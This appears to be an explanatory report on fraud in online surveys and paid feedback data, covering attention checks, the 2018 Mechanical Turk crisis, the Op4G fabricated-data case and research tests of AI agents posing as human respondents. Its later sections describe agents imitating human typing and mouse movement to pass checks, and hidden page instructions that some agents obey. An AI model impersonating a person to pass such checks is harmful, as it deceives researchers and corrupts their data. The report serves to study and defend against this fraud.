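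Excluding people who fail a check can bias a sample, because they may differ from those who pass in education, culture or personality. Oppenheimer and colleagues tested an alternative on another 144 participants. They made the 50 who failed retry until they passed, then asked about the soda. These people offered $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store, much like everyone else, so they probably just hadn't been reading. The researchers therefore recommend putting a check early in a survey and letting people retry. They found no link between failing and age or gender, but say a more diverse sample might show one.

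A company that collects feedback data could use retries in the same way, to keep honest workers whose attention had lapsed. But these checks work best on people who have not seen one before. Many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay, take surveys regularly and learn to recognize them, so they can pass without reading the rest of the survey carefully. Some researchers switched to less obvious checks, such as asking for a birth year at the start and an age at the end.

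### The 2018 crisis on Mechanical Turk

In the summer of 2018, several researchers suddenly received large numbers of poor responses from MTurk, including nonsensical answers to open-ended questions. Many suspected that the respondents were bots, but their IP addresses, which identify internet connections, suggested they were people. Workers abroad were taking surveys meant for Americans. Many hid their location by using virtual private servers, which are rented computers that pass on a user's traffic.

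The problem predated the crisis. Researchers checked the IP addresses of about 24,900 respondents to 38 of their own MTurk surveys. In the summer and fall of 2018, about 20% of respondents had a foreign address or used such a server, but the share had already been above 15% in April 2015. These respondents got in even though the surveys admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks.

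Attention checks removed only some of the respondents with suspicious addresses. In a new survey of 1,440 respondents, 27% had such an address, compared with 17% of those who passed two attention checks.

Some of these workers apparently also looked up answers. In another survey, respondents who used a server got an average of 2.3 out of four questions about American politics right, not far below the 2.7 for those with ordinary American addresses, but they spent 135 seconds on the questions rather than 30. Their answers were also less consistent with each other. Party and political ideology are usually strongly correlated in the United States, and the correlation was 0.86 among ordinary respondents but 0.45 among those using a server. One respondent's answers would not have revealed this, because some Americans are conservative Democrats.

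The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018) suggested that one reason for the surge was inflation in Venezuela, which was heading towards 1 million percent and made even tiny payments in dollars attractive. Venezuela was also the most common country among the foreign workers who had not hidden their location, followed by India.

Later work supported the view that most suspected bots were people. Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021), in *The micro-task market for lemons*, ran three surveys between 2018 and 2020 and found no evidence of a "bot epidemic", although they considered 25% to 35% of the data dubious. Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, reached a similar conclusion from four studies over five years.

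The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes three tests that pointed to people rather than bots. Researchers showed pictures of objects to MTurk workers with a record of poor answers, and 96% used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. These workers also guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, a common human bias. Finally, the researchers invited respondents who looked like bots to video interviews and met people with little or no English. Some of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which sells access to screened respondents, but the video interviews are hard to dismiss as marketing.

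Surveys need different defenses against bots and people. A test that stops bots will admit a person in another country, whereas a location check might stop both. The researchers who had audited their old surveys built a location check that looked up each worker's IP address before the survey opened. In a trial, it blocked 85 of the 406 workers who tried to enter. Only one of those blocked objected, saying they were an American traveling abroad.

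An address check depends on lists of known servers, so a worker can get past it by using an unlisted address. Dennis, Goodson and Pearson (2019), in *Online Worker Fraud and Evolving Threats to the Integrity of MTurk Data*, warned that fraudulent workers would probably keep exploiting this weakness. By December 2020, free tools for filtering out suspicious addresses were available, but Ryan (2020), in *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, found that the fraud was continuing.

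### Response fingerprinting

Survey researchers also use response fingerprinting to find people who answer more than once. Two responses from the same IP address are suspicious, although a family or an office may share one. A cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser, can also reveal a returning respondent. People can evade these checks by changing their IP address and deleting the cookie. A browser fingerprint is harder to change because it combines many details of the browser and device.

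Unusually fast or identical answers are also evidence of fraud. CAPTCHAs are meant to stop programs by setting a puzzle or, in some newer versions, by scoring how human a visitor's behavior appears. Programs can now solve some of the puzzles, and dishonest people can solve them too.

In *Beyond Bot Detection*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested 22 such checks in two surveys. They advertised one on public forums to users of the programming language Rust and paid $10 for each response. The other asked MTurk workers about fake social media profiles and paid $1.75. They decided which responses were valid by reading only the open-ended answers, so that their judgement did not depend on the checks. They classified 239 of the 289 Rust responses and 116 of the 162 MTurk responses as invalid.

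Their counts give these rates for some of the checks:

| Check | Invalid Rust responses caught | Valid Rust responses flagged | Invalid MTurk responses caught | Valid MTurk responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated IP address | 14% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Repeated browser fingerprint | 40% | 0% | 40% | 17% |
| Browser hides its address or shows a different one | 79% | 20% | 97% | 83% |
| Screen size typical of a virtual machine | 34% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
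| CAPTCHA | 3% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Attention check | 78% | 42% | 75% | 39% |
| Two different answers about occupation | 44% | 8% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple question about Rust | 82% | 2% | Not used | Not used |

The question about Rust worked best. It showed a short program and asked for the second line of its output, which is easy for a Rust programmer but hard for an impostor. A company hiring programmers to write sample answers could once have used a similar question, but chatbots can now answer such questions.

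The attention check was a question about respondents' industry, with an instruction to ignore the question and choose the option in italics. It caught more than three-quarters of the invalid responses but also flagged about 40% of the valid ones, evidently because many sincere people misunderstood or missed the instruction. Deleting everyone who failed would have discarded much of the useful data.

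On MTurk, the address check flagged 150 of the 162 responses, and 75% of those it flagged were invalid. But 72% of all the MTurk responses were invalid, so flagging responses at random would have been almost as precise.

People can run bots on virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Signs of virtual machines were common in the Rust survey but almost absent on MTurk, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that MTurk's account registration helps keep bots out. A check that works well on a survey with an open link may therefore catch almost nothing on a platform where the remaining problem is dishonest people.

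Seven simple technical checks, each weak on its own, together caught 49% of the invalid Rust responses, the same share as RelevantID, a commercial fraud detection service. The checks wrongly flagged one of the 50 valid responses, while RelevantID flagged four.

These percentages are rough because each survey had only about 50 valid responses. The labels are also imperfect, since an impostor who wrote sensible prose would have counted as valid. That risk was tolerable in 2021, but a researcher could not label responses this way today, when any respondent can get sensible prose from a chatbot.

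Fraud can also be obvious in a whole dataset even when each response looks normal on its own. The market research magazine Quirk's describes an online survey of IT decision-makers that had previously run by phone. One person in 30 had qualified by phone, but 29 in 30 qualified online. More than 80% of the required responses arrived overnight, with a new one starting about every 20 minutes. The job titles that respondents typed matched the options in a later question exactly, down to the capital letters. But no two respondents gave the same set of multiple-choice answers, so a search for duplicates would have found nothing.

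Companies that collect feedback data can use the same kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on how well any one answer reads. A company that knows how many applicants normally qualify for a task and how quickly they finish can notice when those numbers change. A careful fraudster could vary the timing and let some respondents fail to qualify, but this would make the fraud slower and less profitable.

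### Bogus respondents in opt-in polls

Opt-in polls, in which pollsters recruit people online and usually pay them, attract a similar kind of fraud. To measure how common it was, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues at Pew Research Center compared six sources of respondents in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020). Three were opt-in samples, one was a crowdsourcing platform, and two were panels that researchers had recruited from random samples of home addresses. Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data* reports that 4% to 7% of the opt-in respondents were bogus, meaning that they gave illogical answers or untrue answers about themselves.

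Pew Research Center found that most of these bogus respondents passed the two most common checks, one for attention and one for answering too quickly. An attention check tests only whether people read a question, and dishonest respondents who want to be paid have good reason to read it.

The survey also asked how closely people were following news about China's revised criminal procedure law, a real story that American news outlets had hardly covered. Opt-in respondents were about twice as likely as those recruited by address to claim they were following it.

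A few bogus respondents would do little harm if they answered at random on questions where opinion is evenly split. But they often lean towards "yes", perhaps because a "yes" is more likely to qualify them for a paid survey. The share of "yes" answers in a poll is:

observed share = (1 − b) × true share + b × y

Here *b* is the share of respondents who are bogus, and *y* is the share of bogus respondents who answer "yes". In an invented example, 6% of respondents are bogus, 80% of them say they approve of a politician, and 45% of the real respondents approve. The poll then shows 47% approval. Kennedy and colleagues found that bogus respondents can shift approval ratings by several points.

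The distortion is much worse for rare behavior or opinions. If 1% of real respondents have done something dangerous, and half of the 6% who are bogus say they have, the poll shows 3.9%. About three-quarters of those "yes" answers are false.

This kind of error has led to alarming headlines. A 2020 survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggested that Americans were drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19, but the Association for Psychological Science notes that attempts to replicate it exposed serious problems with the data. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes as almost certainly wrong a poll result in which one in five young Americans supposedly called the Holocaust a myth. Bogus respondents could explain most of that result only if they were far more common among people who claim to be young than in Pew's overall figures.

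Feedback data has rare answers too. If only one in 100 of a chatbot's replies is dangerous, a few careless raters could supply most of the "dangerous" labels. A company could estimate how often raters mislabel harmless replies by including some that it already knows are harmless.

### Vetting workers and recruiting by mail

A researcher running one short survey has little evidence about each respondent, whereas a platform can build up a record of the same people across many surveys. MTurk's approval rating was meant to be such a record, but *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports that requiring a rating of 95% no longer ensures good data.

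CloudResearch therefore vetted workers itself, using measures of their attention and ability along with technical information about them. It assessed about 165,000 MTurk workers, approved about 100,000 and blocked about 65,000. Hauser and colleagues then tested this sorting on 300 approved, 300 blocked and 300 unvetted workers. CloudResearch, which employs most of these researchers, presents the results as evidence that using its approved group improves data quality.

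*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) compared five sources of respondents and found that participants from CloudResearch and Prolific were more likely to pass attention checks than those from MTurk, the survey company Qualtrics or a pool of students. Past behavior therefore seems to be useful evidence, at least while the same person keeps using the account.

However, the Association for Psychological Science reports that people buy and sell MTurk worker accounts on Facebook, and Moss's *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research* describes a market in rented accounts and courses in survey fraud. A buyer also gets the account's good record. Vetting works better if the platform repeats it and watches for a sudden change of device or location.

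Recruiting by mail avoids the problem of fake accounts almost entirely. Researchers choose home addresses at random and invite the people who live there, so nobody can sign up uninvited from abroad or under several names. On one of Pew Research Center's checks for implausible answers, the share of such answers rounded to 0% in both panels recruited by address.

This method is better suited to polling the general public than to collecting most feedback data. If only one person in 30 qualifies, as in the phone survey of IT decision-makers, a company has to contact about 30 people to find each worker. Inviting people at random also doesn't stop them from rushing or asking a chatbot for the answers.

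### When the survey company commits the fraud

All these checks depend on the honesty of the company supplying the respondents. In April 2025, American prosecutors announced charges against eight people connected with two market research companies, Op4G and Slice, in a case involving about $10 million in fabricated survey data. Three of them had pleaded guilty by March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026) reports a fourth plea and at least 64 alleged victims, including Google, Seattle Children's Hospital and several universities.

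The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with a former sales executive of both companies gives the most detailed account. The executive accepted that the government could prove the facts in it. In 2014, executives at Op4G agreed to increase revenue by inventing survey data. They recruited employees, relatives and friends to take the same surveys repeatedly while posing as different people. The conspirators called these recruits "ants" and gave them ID numbers and spreadsheets of survey links. The ants worked from the United States, Serbia, India, Brazil and other countries, and the companies paid them for each survey.

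The clients used some of the usual checks, discarding surveys that were completed too quickly or came repeatedly from one IP address and asking screening questions to exclude people outside the target group. The companies coached the ants to pass these checks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* lists instructions on how to answer the screening questions and how long to stay on a survey. The conspirators also encouraged the ants to use virtual private networks, which hide a user's real IP address.

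An email from March 2020 shows how this worked. It concerned a survey of adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who used a particular type of medication. The executive had tested the survey and told the others it took two to three minutes, although the official estimate was five. He listed the four medication histories the client wanted and said there were no open-ended questions, so an ant could complete the survey by clicking the right boxes, without knowing anything about the disease.

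The companies also sometimes mixed invented responses with real ones, a practice they called "scrambling the eggs". This would have made a fake batch harder to notice, because the real answers kept the overall pattern plausible. According to the plea agreement, fabricated data helped generate about 90% of the companies' revenue over the last six years.

Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026) credits a whistleblower, Kristen Tripphahn, with exposing the scheme, which no client's quality check had done. Tripphahn joined Op4G as chief operating officer in February 2022 and discovered the fraud about six months later, when it had been going on for eight years.

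The researchers who had bought the data could not fix it. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had used Op4G for a study of mindfulness. An FBI agent told him that some of the company's data was real, but that nobody could know how much of his was fake. He discarded all of his data and collected new data. Another team could not tell whether its data was fraudulent, so it asked a journal to retract the team's 2023 study of young adults with cancer.

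AI developers who buy feedback data through vendors face the same risk, because a dishonest vendor would know which checks its workers had to pass. Checking each answer more strictly would only give the vendor another rule to teach its workers. A developer would learn more by interviewing some workers it chose itself, without the vendor present, or by buying part of the data from an unrelated supplier and comparing the results. Even that comparison could miss some fraud. When Victorson repeated his study with new respondents, the numbers changed only slightly and the main findings stayed the same.

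## Tests of AI agents against survey checks

An AI agent can complete a questionnaire unattended. Since late 2025, several research teams have tested such agents on surveys with many checks. The agents pass almost every attention check, but most can still be detected in some other way.

### An agent that passes attention checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an agent with two parts. One part read each survey page and entered the answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The other part, OpenAI's o4-mini model, chose the answers. A prompt of about 500 words gave the model an invented person's age, education, income and other traits. The model also kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them.

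The experiments produced 43,800 evaluations across 139 questions. In the main test, the agent answered 20 published attention checks 300 times each and made ten mistakes, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have done anything impossible, such as visiting the moon. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. It was less convincing on state capitals, getting 74.8% of them right, which Westwood considers unrealistic for a typical person.

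Westwood also calculated how many fake answers would change which candidate leads a poll. This depends on how many more supporters the leader has in the sample:

leader's advantage in people = lead in the poll × number of respondents

Westwood found that 10 to 52 fake answers would have been enough to reverse the lead across seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average. In a poll of that size, a lead of one percentage point is about 16 people, so 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it.

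These numbers are small mainly because the polls were so close. They also count only fake answers in the final sample, and getting answers into the sample is harder than the small numbers suggest. If a company invites panel members at random, 1% of a sample will be fake only if about 1% of the panel is, which means 1,000 fake accounts in a panel of 100,000. Westwood acknowledges that a manipulator would have to create accounts and be selected, and that polls using random home addresses are probably immune.

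### What the test left out

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood withheld the agent's code, so nobody can independently verify the results. They also point out that the agent took a survey in isolation, without the account history that a platform such as Prolific can check.

They also object that Westwood treats three problems as one. Some people have a chatbot help with a few answers. Others give an agent the link to a survey and let it finish. An agent could also, in principle, run its own panel account without human involvement, which would require a believable history as well as believable answers. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, but not that it can maintain a panel account.

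Two of the five critics have an interest in defending paid panels, since Andrew Gordon works for Prolific and David Rothschild used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the critics' reply in May 2026. Still, their point about panels is correct. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that agents so far seem to be rare at most survey companies.

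A similar dispute arose over behavioral experiments. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, a research group accepts that the response-time patterns it had reported were not enough to show that bots had entered one of its Prolific datasets. But the group also presents videos of agents completing three typical kinds of experiment with only prompting.

The missing code is less of a problem for the findings on attention checks, because other researchers have got similar results with their own agents. Westwood's broader conclusion, that agents make most current detection methods obsolete, has held up less well.

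### Reading the page's code

An agent can pass a check without doing what the designer intended. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents pass attention checks by reasoning or by finding the answers in the page's code. Their survey had one page of text questions and one page of choices between pairs of images. Three small language models that could not see images passed the attention checks on both pages every time.

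The code for the image page had revealed the answers. Web designers usually attach a short description to each image, which screen readers read aloud to blind people, and the image's file name can reveal just as much about what it shows. When the researchers replaced these labels with meaningless ones, the models still finished the survey, but their accuracy on the image check fell towards the 50% expected from guessing.

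Removing the labels works less well against vision models. The researchers also tested three of these, giving each a screenshot of every page. Two never completed the survey, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B still did well on the image check without the labels. All the models were small enough to run on one ordinary machine, so a leading model would probably do better. Removing the labels would also exclude blind respondents.

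Westwood's agent had a model describe each image, so it did not need the page's labels. These results therefore do not mean that it used the same shortcut.

### Nine agents and eighteen checks

*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) compared nine agents that people can download or buy. In January and February 2026, each agent completed the same survey 40 times. The survey asked for words that people associate with AI, ratings and a short written explanation. For comparison, the researchers had answers from 3,242 people on Prolific.

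Three of the agents were fully open, combining a downloadable model with Nanobrowser, a free extension that lets a model control the Chrome browser. Two were mixed, using Nanobrowser with a commercial model. The other four were closed commercial products. The researchers told every agent to pose as a person of a given age and gender, to type instead of pasting, and to ignore embedded commands.

The survey had 16 pass-or-fail checks and two measures of timing. No single check reliably caught all nine agents, and the open and closed ones failed different checks. These four were the most informative:

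| Agent | Type | Low reCAPTCHA score | Ticked an invisible checkbox | Followed the "mango" instruction | Tried to paste | Cost per survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 | Open | 8% | 60% | 100% | 0% | Electricity |
| Ministral 3 | Open | 30% | 50% | 100% | 0% | Electricity |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Open | 10% | 70% | 100% | 0% | Electricity |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mixed | 0% | 95% | 100% | 0% | $0.04 |
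| GPT-4o | Mixed | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% | $0.60 |
| Browser Use | Closed | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | $0.05 |
| Perplexity Comet | Closed | 0% | 15% | 0% | 100% | $0.50 |
| GPT Agent | Closed | 60% | 3% | 0% | 100% | $0.50 |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | Closed | 100% | 58% | 0% | 0% | $1.81 |

reCAPTCHA v3 is one of the newer CAPTCHAs that score visitors' behavior. The "mango" instruction told respondents to name mango as their favorite ice cream flavor. It was in the page's code, inside a box too small for people to see the text. All five agents that used Nanobrowser followed it every time. They received only the page's code, whereas the closed agents also worked from screenshots.

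*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) also recorded paste events from Perplexity's agent. It found that asking respondents which AI tools they had used was surprisingly effective. But in the test by Rilla and colleagues, where the prompt told agents to pass as human, only Gemini 2.5 Flash regularly admitted using AI, in 40% of its runs.

Some checks, including Cloudflare's screening for automated traffic, caught none of the nine agents, although Cloudflare had stopped another agent, Skyvern, in a pilot. GensparkAI, also a candidate, was excluded because it refused on ethical grounds to complete the survey.

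The table also implies that a researcher who combined the mango instruction, the reCAPTCHA score and the record of pasting would have caught all 360 runs. But five of the nine agents used the same browser extension, and the mango instruction worked largely because of how that extension operated in early 2026. An update that added screenshots might defeat the instruction.

### Hidden instructions

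Besides the mango instruction, Rilla and colleagues hid five others in the survey, which together caught only one run. Two asked for text about chocolate or paprika, and three told any AI system to copy out its prompt. Earlier research had suggested that requests for the prompt would work better against advanced agents, but here they never worked. The mango instruction differed from the others in its wording, its place in the survey and how the researchers hid it, so it is unclear why it succeeded.

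Hidden instructions can catch respondents that other checks miss. In the earlier study with the "hazelnut" instruction, Rilla and colleagues found the word in the answers of 16 participants, or 1.6%. Only two of the 16 had a low reCAPTCHA score. But a few participants who passed every check gave identical, nonsensical answers, which suggests that the instruction also missed some cases.

A hidden instruction also catches only people or programs that pass the page's code to a model. It does little against ordinary AI assistance, because someone who reads the question and types it into a chatbot never copies the hidden text.

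### How much open-text answers reveal

Rilla and colleagues conclude that open-text answers distinguish agents from people better than ratings or behavior do. They turned each text into numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how far apart the two groups were:

distance = √ Σ [(human average − agent average)² / variance]

The sum has 1,024 terms for a text but only one for a rating or a completion time. The median distance for text was 21.1 for the open agents, 16.9 for the mixed agents and 16.0 for the closed agents. Distances for ratings and behavior were far smaller.

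Much of that difference comes from the formula. If each of the 1,024 numbers in a text measure differs by half a standard deviation, the distance is √(1,024 × 0.25), or 16, while a single rating that differs by the same amount has a distance of 0.5. A random group of 40 people would typically be about 5 away from everyone else on a text measure by chance. The agents' answers clearly differed from human ones, but the comparison does not show that text is the best signal.

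A difference between group averages also doesn't identify individual agents. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) tested existing text detectors on individual respondents. In one set of results, Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.87 on generated answers, but only 0.50 to 0.55 when an agent filled in the survey. A language model that judged the answers directly scored 0.43 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Researchers may do better by comparing each answer with many human answers to the same question, since general detectors don't use data on how people usually answer it.

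### Agents built to avoid detection

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose designers had tried to adjust them to beat the checks. Rilla and colleagues did not adjust their agents for this purpose.

The researchers started with 12 tests and gave them to 211 people in person, to be sure that the respondents were human. They ruled out some tests because more than 16% of these people failed them, and others because agents passed them as easily as people did. Each of the five remaining tests flagged fewer than 2% of the people and more than 40% of commercial agents with simple instructions. These five tests were typing patterns, a multipart task that is easy for models but hard for people, two hidden instructions, and reCAPTCHA.

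| Who took the survey | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People in person | 2.4% |
| Three commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| The same agents with an improved version of Westwood's prompt | 100% |
| The same agents with that prompt and some human help | 67% to 100% |
| Six agents by experts who did not know the tests | 100% |
| One agent whose designer knew the tests and could practice on them | 0% of the four it attempted |

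Typing patterns alone identified every agent that worked without help except the one in the last row, and wrongly flagged no people. This is strong evidence that agents have not made detection hopeless. But the researchers had only Westwood's prompt, not the code that imitated human typing, which matters more here than for attention checks. So nobody knows how well Westwood's own agent would have done.

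The agent in the last row did not attempt reCAPTCHA, because evading it would have broken browsers' terms of use. It took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not make money. That is true for this survey, but costs could fall, and some feedback work pays far more. Even at $6.23, an agent would be very profitable on an expert task that paid $50.

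The typing test also requires typed text, so a company whose feedback tasks involve only clicks would have to add a written question.

Survey companies report similar success with their own checks. Prolific says a check it launched in February 2026 caught all five agents the company tested. CloudResearch claims it can detect agents from mouse movements and timing with 100% accuracy "under current conditions". Both companies sell access to respondents. CloudResearch has also announced a $50,000 contest, run independently by MIT, to build an agent that evades detection. The contest should be more informative than the company's own tests, because the entrants will be trying to evade detection.

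### Moving images

Some researchers look for tasks that people can do and models cannot. Bleeker and Gotsch (2025), in *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)*, made short videos in which a number and its background consist of the same random black and white pixels. Each frame looks like noise, but people can read the number when the video plays because it moves differently from the background.

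In a survey of 182 managers on Prolific, 181 (99.5%) entered the right number, in 10.7 seconds on average. All 27 students who took the test in a laboratory also passed. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on every attempt, even after the researchers explained how the illusion works. Gemini made up numbers, while GPT-5 tried several ways of analyzing the video with code and then gave up. These attempts all used the same hidden number, so they are little evidence of how often a model might succeed with other numbers.

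Larger tests had similar results. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) used 451 videos with hidden words, objects and scenes. People recognized 98% of them, and every model tested recognized none. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 600 moving-dot puzzles in a live browser. People scored 99.6%. The best agent scored 16.8%, about what guessing among the six possible answers would give (16.7%).

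Some informal tests used even newer models. The designer Eric Lu made Ghost Font, which hides short messages among moving dots. According to Popular Science, Lu found that Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could not read them. But Tom's Guide's *Someone created a 'Ghost Font' that humans can read but AI can't* reports that some developers got models to read the messages by explaining the illusion or having a model analyze the animation frame by frame. None of these tests included GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

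The weakness therefore seems to lie in how current models process video, and ordinary software may be able to make up for it. Bleeker and Gotsch expect that a specialized program could find the number by comparing frames, and any agent could use such a program once someone had written it. Small flaws in a video may also help agents. In the study by Upadhyay and colleagues, recognition of hidden words rose from almost zero to 85.7% once the signal was strong enough.

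A person can also complete the test for an agent. Rilla and colleagues note that many agents let their user take over at an obstacle such as a CAPTCHA. The test would still limit how many surveys one person could automate at once, but it would not show whether the person or the agent had answered the other questions. The test is also unsuitable for some people with poor vision, and Bleeker and Gotsch recommend a warning for people with photosensitive epilepsy.

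*Detecting Vision-Enabled AI Respondents in Behavioral Research Through Cognitive Traps* proposes replacing such tests as models improve. Its five kinds of question, all based on known weaknesses of vision models, caught 97.1% of 526 agents, compared with 2.3% for traditional methods. They also flagged 4.1% of 1,007 presumed humans. Researchers can keep replacing the tests only as long as they can find new weaknesses that people do not share.

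### Which checks last

How long a check is likely to work depends on what it relies on:

| What the check relies on | Examples | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in ability | Attention checks, visual illusions, moving images | A better model or a specialized program |
| A quirk of the agent's software | Hidden instructions, invisible checkboxes, pasting, typing patterns | An update, or a designer who knows the check |
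| The cost of faking a history | Identity checks, a long record on one account | A real member who uses an agent, or a bought account |

Relying on tasks that AI agents can't yet do is risky because a single new model can defeat such a check in every survey at once. Attention checks already no longer work against agents. Checks that use moving images have worked for longer, at least from the models of early 2025 to those of spring 2026, but they may not work against the next release.

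Quirks can disappear just as quickly, but a researcher can use several and keep them secret. The best evidence for secrecy comes from Zhang and colleagues, who caught all six agents whose designers did not know the checks and never caught the one whose designer did. One agent is a small sample, but the result fits the survey fraud case in which a company coached its workers to pass clients' checks. The result also means that publishing a good check makes it less useful. The materials for these 12 tests are now public, so anyone who builds an agent can practice on them.

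Checks on an account's history should stay effective longest, because a better model does not make a history much easier to fake. Even an agent that writes perfect answers needs two years to build a two-year record. Zhang and colleagues found that platforms with few suspicious respondents used enrollment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents. This evidence is indirect, since such platforms may differ in other ways. Nobody appears to have published the direct test that Rothschild and colleagues call for, in which agents try to keep accounts on a real panel for a long time.

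Account histories can also miss agents, because a real member with a good record can start using one at any time or sell the account to someone who will.

Even so, weak checks are more useful when accounts are expensive. Suppose a survey pays $1, an agent costs 5 cents to run, and a convincing account costs $50 to set up. If checks catch the agent in 5% of surveys and the platform then closes the account, the agent earns an average of about $18 after running costs, which doesn't cover the $50. If checks catch it in only 1% of surveys, it earns about $94 and the fraud is profitable. If accounts were free, the fraud would be profitable in both cases.

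A platform could not safely close accounts after one failure, though. In the in-person test, 2.4% of people failed at least one of the five best checks. An honest worker with a 2.4% chance of failing in each survey would lose their account after about 42 surveys on average. The platform would have to wait for repeated failures, which a researcher running a single survey cannot observe.

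## How often paid respondents and annotators use AI

Tests of what AI agents can do don't measure how many paid workers run an agent or ask a chatbot for some of their answers. Published estimates of that share range from below 1% to more than 80%, mostly because the studies differ in task, platform and method of detecting AI use.

### Writing tasks and open questions

The best-known estimate comes from a very small experiment by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. They then trained a classifier on summaries written by ChatGPT and summaries that people had written for the same task before ChatGPT existed. The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) at least a 50% probability of being machine-generated, and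 15 of them (33%) at least a 98% probability. The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects only the choice of threshold. With so few summaries, the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

The workers' keystrokes supported the classifier's results. Five workers typed their whole summary, and the classifier flagged none of these summaries at the stricter threshold. Pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use, because workers often pasted phrases from the abstract. But 13 of the pasted summaries contained hardly any text from the abstract, and the classifier flagged 10 of them.

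A month later, the researchers repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 33% to 35% of them used a model. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had copied and pasted text, and 9% of the others. Even if all the flags on the others were mistakes, and the classifier made such mistakes equally often for workers who had copied and pasted, the corrected estimate would be about 27%.

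The researchers chose this task because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. People are less tempted to use AI on ordinary surveys. In the summer of 2025, *A Penny for Your Prompts* looked for AI use in a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. Zane Xu and Nathan Malkin suspected AI use if a participant both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk.

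Each group had only about 50 people, so the 8% is four participants, and the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The MTurk figure may partly reflect organized fraud, since 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for Prolific from a larger sample of 928 people. The researchers' tool flags people who paste text or press far fewer keys than their answer would need. The researchers then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final answer by hand. About 9% of participants had submitted text they could not have typed, even though the researchers had taken steps to deter this. The method doesn't show whether the text came from a chatbot, a website or another person.

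An estimate based on wording is much higher. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) compared answers from before 2022 with answers from after ChatGPT's release, across seven surveys. According to *A Penny for Your Prompts*, they estimated that roughly 30% of recent open-ended answers were machine-generated. This figure is less convincing than one based on keystrokes, because survey answers are short and text detectors are unreliable on short passages.

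Asking people whether they used AI misses many who did. In Veselovsky and colleagues' Prolific experiment on preventing AI use, 31 workers either finished impossibly fast or pasted in leftover text from ChatGPT's website. Only 11 of them admitted using a model.

### Counting agents

AI agents seem to be much rarer than people using chatbots. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and checked whether a program was operating each browser. They flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform.

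Even the flagged respondents looked more like scripted bots than AI agents. Retraction Watch reports that their answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the AI agents the researchers tested on the survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

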